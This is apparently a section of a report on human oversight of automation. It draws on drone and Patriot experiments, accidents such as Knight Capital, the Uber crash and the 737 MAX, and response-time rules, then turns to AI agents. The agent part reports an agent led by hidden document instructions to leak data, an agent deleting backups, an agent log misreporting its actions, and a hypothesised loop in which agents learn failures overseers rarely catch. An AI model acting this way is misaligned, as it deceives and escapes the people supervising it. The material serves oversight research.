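Removing the computer's help can also leave people with too much to do. Cummings and colleagues describe military personnel's preliminary reactions to two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The users found that a detailed display with simple filtering created too much work. A graphical display, with an algorithm that narrowed down the options, gave them too little detail to understand the problem fully. A reviewer with only the second display might have to trust the computer because they could not check it.

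Time pressure may make people use automation more often without making them less critical of it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people rely more on automation when hurried, using a task in which a planner matched missiles to missions. People used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

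Requiring approval doesn't prevent misplaced trust. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review experiments by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones. The drones proposed plans, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually right, operators got into the habit of accepting them automatically. Under higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more targets that they should have left alone.

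### Using extra time to check

Reviewers who check a machine's work may lose much of the time it was supposed to save. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which people planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. Participants took longer when automation was high, because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid's suggestions. An organisation that bases its veto window on how long the task takes by hand may therefore make the window too short.

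One way to encourage checking is to make people wait before they can approve. The closest any of these experiments came was a test of switching between the cameras of two distant drones. In one version, the picture changed immediately. In another, the view took seven and a half seconds to rise to a simulated height of about 12,000 feet, pause there for two seconds and descend to the second drone. A third let the operator look around from above and decide when to descend.

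The slower transitions could improve operators' decisions about where to point the camera, even though they delayed the new picture by several seconds. The results favoured letting the operator control the view from above. But operators had something useful to look at during the delay, so the experiment provides little evidence about an approval button that stays grey for seven seconds. A blank delay might help a person who was about to click too soon, but it gives no new information to someone who has already read everything on the screen.

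Designers might also require approval for risky actions and allow a veto for routine ones, but other experiments that Ruff and Calhoun report suggest a drawback. Operators assigned jobs to drones and then planned new routes for them, with low or high automation for each task. They worked faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a busier follow-up experiment, operators sometimes acted on a false belief about how the automation was set up. If a system mixes approval and veto, an operator might wait for an approval request while the system goes ahead because it has received no veto.

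### When approval is safer than a veto

If people judge proposals equally well under both arrangements, only the unanswered ones matter to the choice between consent and exception. Suppose that a share p of these are wrong, that carrying out a wrong one costs H, and that holding up a right one costs D. The average loss for each unanswered proposal is then (1 − p) × D under consent and p × H under exception, so consent is better when

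H / D > (1 − p) / p

If one unanswered proposal in a hundred is wrong, management by consent is better than management by exception when a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. A mistaken missile strike easily exceeds that threshold, but a reconnaissance drone photographing the wrong field probably doesn't. Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that management by exception is acceptable for releasing weapons, but think high automation may suit reconnaissance.

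This may also explain why Ruff and colleagues found no difference in 2004. Their operators usually acted before the veto window closed, so the computer rarely proceeded without a response. A fair test of approval and veto needs operators who are sometimes too busy to respond, and enough wrong proposals to show what happens when they don't.

Requiring consent also helps when evidence of a problem builds up slowly. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals to let pilots choose more of their own flight paths while controllers dealt only with exceptions. They briefed controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of such a system and tested how they would work in it. A controller who steps in early may have little reason to overrule the pilot, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to solve the problem. If pilots needed approval to change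 course, the controller could withhold it until the situation was clearer.

That works only if it is safe to wait. If two aircraft are already converging, withholding approval for a turn that would separate them makes a collision more likely. D is then very large, so the system should act unless somebody stops it.

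## Accident investigations and the response times that safety rules assume

The operators in these experiments knew that their mistakes couldn't destroy a real aircraft. Accident investigators study people whose decisions had real consequences, often with recordings that show, to the second, what the machine did and when somebody responded. They can also look at things an experiment leaves out, such as how an army trained its crews or why a company switched off a safety system.

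Accident investigations can't show how often supervision works, because a crew that correctly rejects a false target seldom prompts an inquiry. If supervisors caught 99 of every 100 failures, investigators would see only the one that supervisors missed. The cases below therefore help explain how supervision fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

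In the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

- The Tornado begins its descent. Its flight path now fits the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
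- The battery's equipment sends a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, and gets no reply.
- The crew has about one minute to decide whether to engage. It fires, and the missile kills both airmen instantly.

A minute is four times the veto window that Cummings and colleagues give for Patriot's automatic mode. The Patriot crew's bigger problem was that they had nothing to show the target was friendly. The computer's description of anti-radiation missiles was very broad because engineers had based it on missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about. A second, simpler identification code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by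 radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

The British board of inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the soldiers thought a missile was coming straight at them, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

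The second shootdown followed from a measure meant to prevent a repeat of the first, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist, worked on Patriot for the US Army over several decades and led its research into the shootdowns. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to check the target again.

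Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

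Commanders had tried to turn management by exception into management by consent, but they used a control that already meant something else. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. More time might not have helped, since the officer had no reason to think the order needed checking. Operators in the drone experiments made a similar mistake when they acted on a false belief about how the automation was set up.

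An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The board knew the target was false, while the crew may never have been certain what they had engaged.

### Rare errors among thousands of friendly flights

American Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the war, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that this is an error rate of 18 percent. The two aircraft were a much smaller share of the friendly aircraft that were flying.

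The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Department, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few enemy missiles, even this low rate meant that nearly a fifth of the engagements hit a friendly aircraft. To bring that down to one engagement in a hundred, Patriot and its crews would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. Two events are too few to estimate any of these rates well, and several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft, but the rarity of the errors explains why a crew could trust the system for weeks without seeing it fail.

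The crew's training was also poorly suited to the situation they faced. The board says that Patriot's largely automatic procedures and its training in trusting the software suited a heavy missile attack, when most tracks are hostile and hesitation is the main danger. But in 2003, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one.

Automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little friendly traffic. Hawley says that the Army's original guidance for Patriot was not to use it. That changed after automatic mode appeared to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had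 trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied.

In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) had warned that operators of automated air defences might be slow to detect an abnormal situation, and that their skills might decay until they could no longer intervene in time. Hawley had argued with the Army about automatic mode for years, so he isn't neutral, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the crews' trust in the system.

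In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts anybody can do this reliably, and says a badly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice.

Immediately after the second shootdown, every Patriot launch was made subject to the Air Force's approval, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire incident much less likely, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

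### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events. The times given here come from their summary, as reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

| Time | What happened |
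|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund's computer program starts selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the contracts falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed trading firms pass 27,000 contracts around among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
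| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their normal prices |

The contracts, known as E-Minis, track the value of 500 large American companies. The fund had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, so the program sold faster whenever volume rose. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. If high-speed traders then passed the same few contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, although no new buyers had appeared. The sale took 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, made partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time, the same fund had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

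A person watching the price had several minutes to notice that something was wrong, but only about 15 seconds during the final plunge. Hardly anyone could have worked out the cause in that time, let alone halted all trading. The exchange's computer paused trading because its rules predicted that further orders would set off a cascade of falling prices, a prediction that didn't require identifying the cause.

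Five seconds is also too short for a person to study the market. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says that the pause let participants enter, change or cancel orders, and that this started the recovery. Computers probably handled many of those orders. The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. But the regulators also reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. The fund's program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, over the next six minutes while prices rose, so the shortage of buyers seems to have mattered at least as much as the fund's selling.

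### Automatic pauses that made the fall worse

Many firms that traded individual shares had their own automatic pauses. Their systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation before restarting. This division of labour is sensible for each firm, but these firms were also the market's usual buyers, and other people's sell orders kept arriving after they stopped.

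The traders had to find out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much their firms had lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades and leave them with unwanted positions. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they hadn't heard about it yet. Some went back to trading by hand, but could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many withdrew from the market altogether.

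For some shares, the only remaining offers to buy were at a penny. Market makers, firms that must always quote a price, had posted these offers to meet the rule without expecting anybody to accept them. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below the shares' starting prices. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers of the futures contract together, whereas the firms' pauses removed buyers and left sellers active. A safe state for one firm can therefore endanger the market. Regulators soon applied the exchange's approach to individual shares. Under rules that the SEC approved in June 2010, all US exchanges would halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price swung 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*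 (2010). That is 60 times as long as the pause on 6 May, and it gives people enough time to check whether a price is a mistake.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to the previous week, when a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003.

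- At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight computer starts sending staff e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before trading begins, and nobody acts on them.
- At 9:30 the market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders and fails to recognise when it has bought or sold enough.
- Around the same time, senior staff see large positions building up in an account that should hold little.
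- At about 10:15, Knight stops the orders.

In 45 minutes, the router made four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them, and lost more than $460 million closing them. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

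After the market opened, Knight's staff spent most of their time trying to understand the problem, in the terms of the veto condition, rather than noticing it. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

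Knight could have stopped the router before looking for the fault, but it had no procedure for doing so. Stopping a router that handled perhaps 1 percent of US share trading would have cost much less than leaving it on. The staff may not have realised this while they were looking for the cause, and they may have expected to find it within a minute or two. In hindsight, they should have given up the search sooner.

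The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions had built up there at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit in about one second. A computer could have used the limit to stop the orders without any information about Power Peg.

The SEC calls the 97 e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read messages of that kind. The SEC order doesn't give the number of similar messages that arrived on days when nothing was wrong, so nobody can tell whether a reasonably careful employee would have recognized these as a warning.

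### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and most of the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

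| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but doesn't identify her as a pedestrian | Looking down towards a phone |
| 1.2 seconds | Identifies a bicycle moving into its path, too late to brake safely | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still doesn't brake hard | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 miles per hour | Begins to steer |

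The 1.2-second figure comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The operator braked only after the impact.

The car approached at 45 miles per hour, a speed at which it would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average take-over time in the driving studies, could have stopped on a dry road in about 85 metres. This comparison is slightly unfair to the operator, because the car's sensors may have detected Herzberg in the dark before a person could have seen her. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

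The car did not alert the operator to the object it had detected. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by KQED, Uber relied on the operator to intervene but had not designed the system to give a warning. Only someone already watching the road could have used the full 5.6 seconds. When the operator looked up, about one second remained, which is less time than almost any driver needs to take control and steer around an obstacle.

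Uber's engineers had also turned off the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had designed that system not to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber disabled emergency braking to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour. This was partly reasonable, because a test car that keeps braking hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags will eventually cause a rear-end collision. But it meant Uber relied on a person for the part of the job that allowed the least time to react.

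The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators. The operator had been on the road for only 19 minutes that evening and was on a second lap of a familiar route. Uber later made the manufacturer's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

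Investigators can't calculate from this crash how often Uber's operators prevented a crash. They would need a record of every time an operator took over and an estimate of what the car would have done otherwise. A company can record the takeovers, but the estimate usually requires a simulation, because nobody can observe what the car would have done once the operator has intervened.

### Nuclear plants: no credit for the first minutes

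Nuclear engineers allow for slow human response by assuming in safety analyses that operators do nothing useful for a fixed period after an accident begins. German designers use 30 minutes, and many older American analyses use 10. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that depend on the type of accident and on what the operators have to do.

Operators may act sooner if they know what to do, but the rule doesn't allow the designer to rely on this. If a pipe breaks, automatic equipment must shut down the reactor and start cooling the core, and the plant must stay safe for the whole period even if the operators do nothing. After that, the designer can rely on operators for tasks such as switching to another water supply, provided they have enough time to do them.

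These periods are much longer than a trained crew needs to press a button. They allow time to diagnose the problem and to correct the diagnosis if it is wrong. An automatic safe state doesn't protect a plant if operators can cancel it before they understand what is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators cut the flow less than three minutes later because they had misread the state of the plant.

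The nuclear rule works partly because a shut-down reactor is much safer than a running one, although it still needs cooling. Designers also accept that false alarms will cause some unnecessary shutdowns. Such a shutdown costs the power company money, whereas a similar shutdown in flight could make an aircraft crash.

### A few seconds for pilots

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so certification rules have to rely on pilots much earlier. Under American guidance, test pilots checking what happens if an autopilot fails in cruise wait three seconds after an ordinary pilot would recognise the failure. During an approach, when pilots are paying closer attention, the wait is one second. The aircraft must remain safe during the wait.

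Like most take-over times, the three seconds don't include the time people need to notice a failure for themselves. This may not matter much for an obvious failure, such as a sudden roll, but recognizing a failure that looks like several others may take most of the available time.

The response times that safety rules assume became important after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a system called MCAS responded by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS could do this for more than nine seconds at a time. If the pilots countered it with the switches on their control columns, it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

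Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that, years before the crashes, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

The NTSB criticised the assumption in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS pushed the nose down, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. A faulty sensor also set off other warnings. The control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The accident crews had to find the important problem among these warnings, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

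The NTSB objected mainly to how Boeing had tested the pilots' response, rather than to a particular number of seconds. It recommended that American regulators require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure combine to affect that response. A longer assumed time would have helped only if it came from tests that included the whole failure. For example, the captain of the first crew countered MCAS more than twenty times, often quickly, but the crew never found out how to switch it off. Under a rule that measured only the time to the first action, most of those responses would have counted as successes.

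### Alerts and kill functions in European trading

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require a firm's monitoring system to produce an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it, but they set no time limit for staff to respond. Staff must monitor trading while it happens, and they need the authority and knowledge to respond. The firm must also have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders.

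At Knight's average pace, the faulty router would have made more than 7,000 trades before a five-second alert appeared. If a trader had then taken 30 seconds to read the alert and cancel everything, the router would have made about 52,000 trades instead of four million, but Knight would still have been left with about $86 million in unwanted positions.

The regulation therefore also requires limits that apply before an order reaches the market. They must block orders that are too large or too far from the current price, and they can stop a program that repeats the same trade too often. The kill function is for problems these limits miss. It cancels orders but cannot undo completed trades, so even if it works instantly, people must still decide what to do with the positions the firm already has.

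### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, but a coding agent is not automatically among them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, disregard its output, and halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article also mentions automation bias.

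Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say how quickly a person must be able to notice a problem, or how long the system may take to halt after somebody presses the stop button. It requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For certain systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it. This is management by consent, but the article sets no minimum time for looking at the match.

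| Rule | Time it specifies | What protects people meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| German nuclear design practice | 30 minutes with no reliance on operators | Automatic shutdown and cooling |
| US guidance on autopilot failures | 3 seconds after recognition in cruise, 1 second on approach | Limits on how far the aircraft may deviate |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | 5 seconds for an alert, none for the human response | Automatic limits on orders |
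| Article 14 of the AI Act | None | Left to the provider, in proportion to the risk |

The Act's omission of a specific response time is defensible, because no single time would suit both systems that rank job applications over several days and systems that control machinery in fractions of a second. The nuclear and aviation rules each cover one kind of machine, with a known set of failures. Technical standards could later specify times for particular uses of the systems the Act covers.

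Until they do, a provider could satisfy the wording with a stop button that nobody could press in time. The requirement that oversight be effective ought to rule this out, but an inspector would have to argue that from general wording. A provider could make the argument easier by publishing its time budget, along with the response time it expects and the tests behind that expectation.

Providers have until 2 December 2027 to do this for stand-alone high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendment set the later dates.

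### Stopping first and deciding later

Where there is too little time for a person to respond, engineers in several of these industries have a machine put the system into a safe state using a simple rule. People still make the decisions that need judgment, such as what went wrong and when to restart, but they make them while less is going wrong. For example, a reactor shuts down before its operators understand the accident, and an exchange halts trading before anybody knows why the price is falling.

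The mechanism that stops an automated system should be simpler than that system and separate from it. Knight's router was no longer tracking how many shares it had bought, so it couldn't have detected that it had bought too many, but a separate limit on the account could have. Uber's driving system misidentified Herzberg, but the manufacturer's separate emergency braking might have responded to her.

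False alarms limit how much designers can rely on automatic stops. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous failure will also stop the system when nothing is wrong, and a firm that loses money on each false stop will be tempted to raise the threshold or turn the safeguard off, as Uber did. False stops are less of a problem when they are brief and lose little money. A futures exchange loses very little from a five-second pause, so it can tolerate many unnecessary ones.

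Some systems cannot be made safe by stopping them. If a real missile is coming, holding fire can kill the people Patriot is supposed to protect. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but it also wanted better identification equipment and protected corridors for returning aircraft. The equipment and corridors reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear to the crew as possible targets, so the crew less often has to decide within one minute whether to fire on one.

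Designers can also limit what the machine can do before a person responds. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to stay off if they disagree. It can now act only once for each event, and it can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots still have to recognise the failure, but no longer within four seconds.

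## What these findings predict for people overseeing AI agents

The research on pilots, drivers, missile crews and traders supports six predictions about people who supervise AI agents. Each is specific enough for an experiment to refute.

1. People catch fewer dangerous actions as routine approvals pile up. Mackworth's observers missed more signals after half an hour, and drone operators whose computer was usually right fell into accepting its proposals automatically. The prediction is wrong if people catch a dangerous request as often after 100 harmless ones as after five. Researchers should place the dangerous request at random, because people who get through 100 requests in an hour may have been skimming from the start.
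2. People miss faults that raise no alarm and catch those that do. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to solving the ones they had. The prediction is wrong if people catch silent faults about as often as equally serious ones that make a test fail. Few researchers would expect that, so the size of the gap matters more than its existence.
3. Confident reviewers miss nearly as many faults as doubtful ones. The basis for this is indirect. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people's stated trust in automation often correlates only weakly with how much they depend on it. Trusting a machine isn't the same as being confident in one's own review, but a reviewer who has overlooked a fault has no particular reason to feel unsure. The prediction is wrong if reviewers who say they are certain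 miss far fewer faults than those who say they are guessing.
4. People prevent more harm by approving a few whole plans than by approving many small actions. Fewer requests mean shorter queues and less fatigue, and a plan shows how the steps fit together. The prediction is wrong if, for the same total reviewing time, people let through as much harm with plans as with single actions.
5. A veto fails when the action takes only a few seconds. Drivers who get a warning need 2.72 seconds on average just to touch the controls. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) puts it, a person who arrives after the consequential change is not a meaningful control. The prediction is wrong if people who don't know a bad action is coming regularly stop ones that finish within, say, five seconds. It doesn't cover an agent that announces a deletion and then waits a minute.
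6. Skill at the underlying task protects people more than experience with the tool. Kessel and Wickens found that students watched better after they had steered, while watching did little for their steering. To test this with agents, researchers could have some people write a program by hand while others supervise an agent writing it, then plant faults in the next version. The prediction is wrong if the second group catches as many.

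The fifth prediction is the safest because it is mostly arithmetic. The fourth has the weakest support. Olson and Sarter's pilots were worst at catching faults in how the automation carried out an instruction, and those faults don't appear in a plan. Students who lined up several boxes for the computer to process also recovered worse when the computer stopped.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example of a leak that both kinds of approval could miss. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless by itself. The original plan looked harmless too, and a user who had approved it might never look at the file. Developers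 seem prone to relying on the plan in this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treat an agent's plan as a faithful record of what it did.

The sixth prediction also has a limit, because skill should help programmers only if they open the file and read the faulty code. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't fix this.

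### Pausing and undoing

All six predictions assume that agents resemble older automation in the ways that matter, and in two respects agents should be easier to oversee.

A driver at 70 miles per hour has to work out what is wrong while the car keeps moving, but a programmer can usually pause an agent that is editing files, so nothing gets worse while they think. In the earlier example, the programmer took 31 seconds to stop the deletion of "old-backups", including 18 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do. A programmer who pauses the agent on suspicion alone needs only 13 seconds. If the full deletion takes a minute, nearly four-fifths of the files survive instead of about half.

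The programmer still has to notice the command. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Pausing can also do harm, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

People can have far more time to undo an action than to pause it. If the programmer can restore a deleted folder for 30 days, a check the next morning is soon enough. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions. A scale of harm in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how much actions differ in this respect, from overwriting a scratch file (0) to deleting rows from a company's live database (7) and leaking its entire source code (10). An agent can also destroy the means of undoing its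 work, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the backups.

Mistakes become harder to undo as later work builds on them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Users Check?* that if people confirm an agent's work only at the end, a single error can spread through the later steps and force a complete restart. Confirming every step avoids this but is tedious.

### Why faults may be harder to notice

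Pausing and undoing help only once somebody has noticed a problem, and four other differences should mostly make noticing harder.

A Patriot operator's job is to watch the system, but people who use agents want a finished program or a booked flight, and checking delays it. They often do other work while the agent runs, which is when complacency tends to set in. Most have no training in supervision. Their one advantage over hired operators is that they know what they asked for.

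Some users are also capable supervisors. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that these developers plan the work, supervise it actively and give agents only a few tasks at a time. Oversight should therefore be harder in general when users are the overseers, but less so when they are professionals working in their own field.

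Open-ended tasks also make oversight harder, because nobody can list every failure in advance and set an alarm for it. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close enough to the group's average for the answer to fall within the accepted range. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

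The agent also supplies much of the evidence about its own work. A pilot can check the autopilot against an independent altimeter, but someone overseeing an agent often reads a summary that the agent wrote. Relying on the agent's account could make oversight easier, since the agent can answer questions and its full record may be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

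But a summary can also leave out a mistake or justify it persuasively. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw a participant believe a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two. On balance, this difference should make oversight harder unless the overseer also has a record that the agent didn't write. Hossain and colleagues propose having a separate program compile such a record from the commands the agent ran and their effects.

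Running many agents makes oversight harder too, for the reasons given by the queueing models, although the danger is smaller if each agent waits for an answer. It also creates failures that are hard to see in any one agent's log, such as when one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs.

Slow reactions will therefore probably matter less with agents than research on pilots and drivers suggests, and people will probably miss faults more often than it suggests. The second and third predictions should hold at least as strongly for agents as for older machines. The fifth should matter mainly for actions that nobody can undo.

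### The argument that oversight wears people down

These predictions treat an overseer's abilities as fixed, apart from fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents gradually destroys the abilities it requires. (Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, is not the Mitchell of the drone experiments.)

These findings extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who use agents. Users who can't keep up with everything an agent produces take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

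Mitchell and colleagues then describe how training could make this worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have studied it and withheld approval. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make overseers less careful, so their approvals become even less informative.

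Suppose, as a made-up example, that fresh reviewers reject 60 of every 100 bad plans and tired ones reject 20. The fresh reviewers would label 40 bad plans as good, and the tired ones 80. This could happen without any developer intending it. An agent might even learn which mistakes people rarely look for, and work so that its failures are of that kind.

Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't report anyone observing all of it, but they cite research on parts of it, including a finding that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. A developer can break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before using them in training, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

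### Evidence from agents and evidence by analogy

The claim that oversight wears people down covers two effects: people lose attention over hours and skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues cite some evidence about agents for the loss of attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports approval fatigue among users of the company's coding agent, and developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt distant from the code they had to review. Their other evidence about agents includes a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, which show that some people find the work tedious but not how common the problem is.

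The argument about loss of skill relies mainly on analogy. The cited evidence is a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and older research on automation. None of the people studied was supervising an agent that acts in many steps. The essay study is the weakest support, because reduced brain connectivity during a writing task doesn't establish that a person has become worse at finding mistakes.

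Users of coding agents worry about losing their skills. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 21 experienced users named a decline in their understanding of the codebase as a leading concern. Researchers could check whether these worries are justified by testing how well developers find faults without AI, before and after a year of supervising agents, and comparing them with developers who kept writing code by hand.

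Such a study should also record how much code the supervisors still write themselves. If people lose skill because they stop practising rather than because they supervise, a programmer who supervises agents in the morning and writes code in the afternoon may lose very little skill.

### Planted errors, batch review, breaks and separate roles

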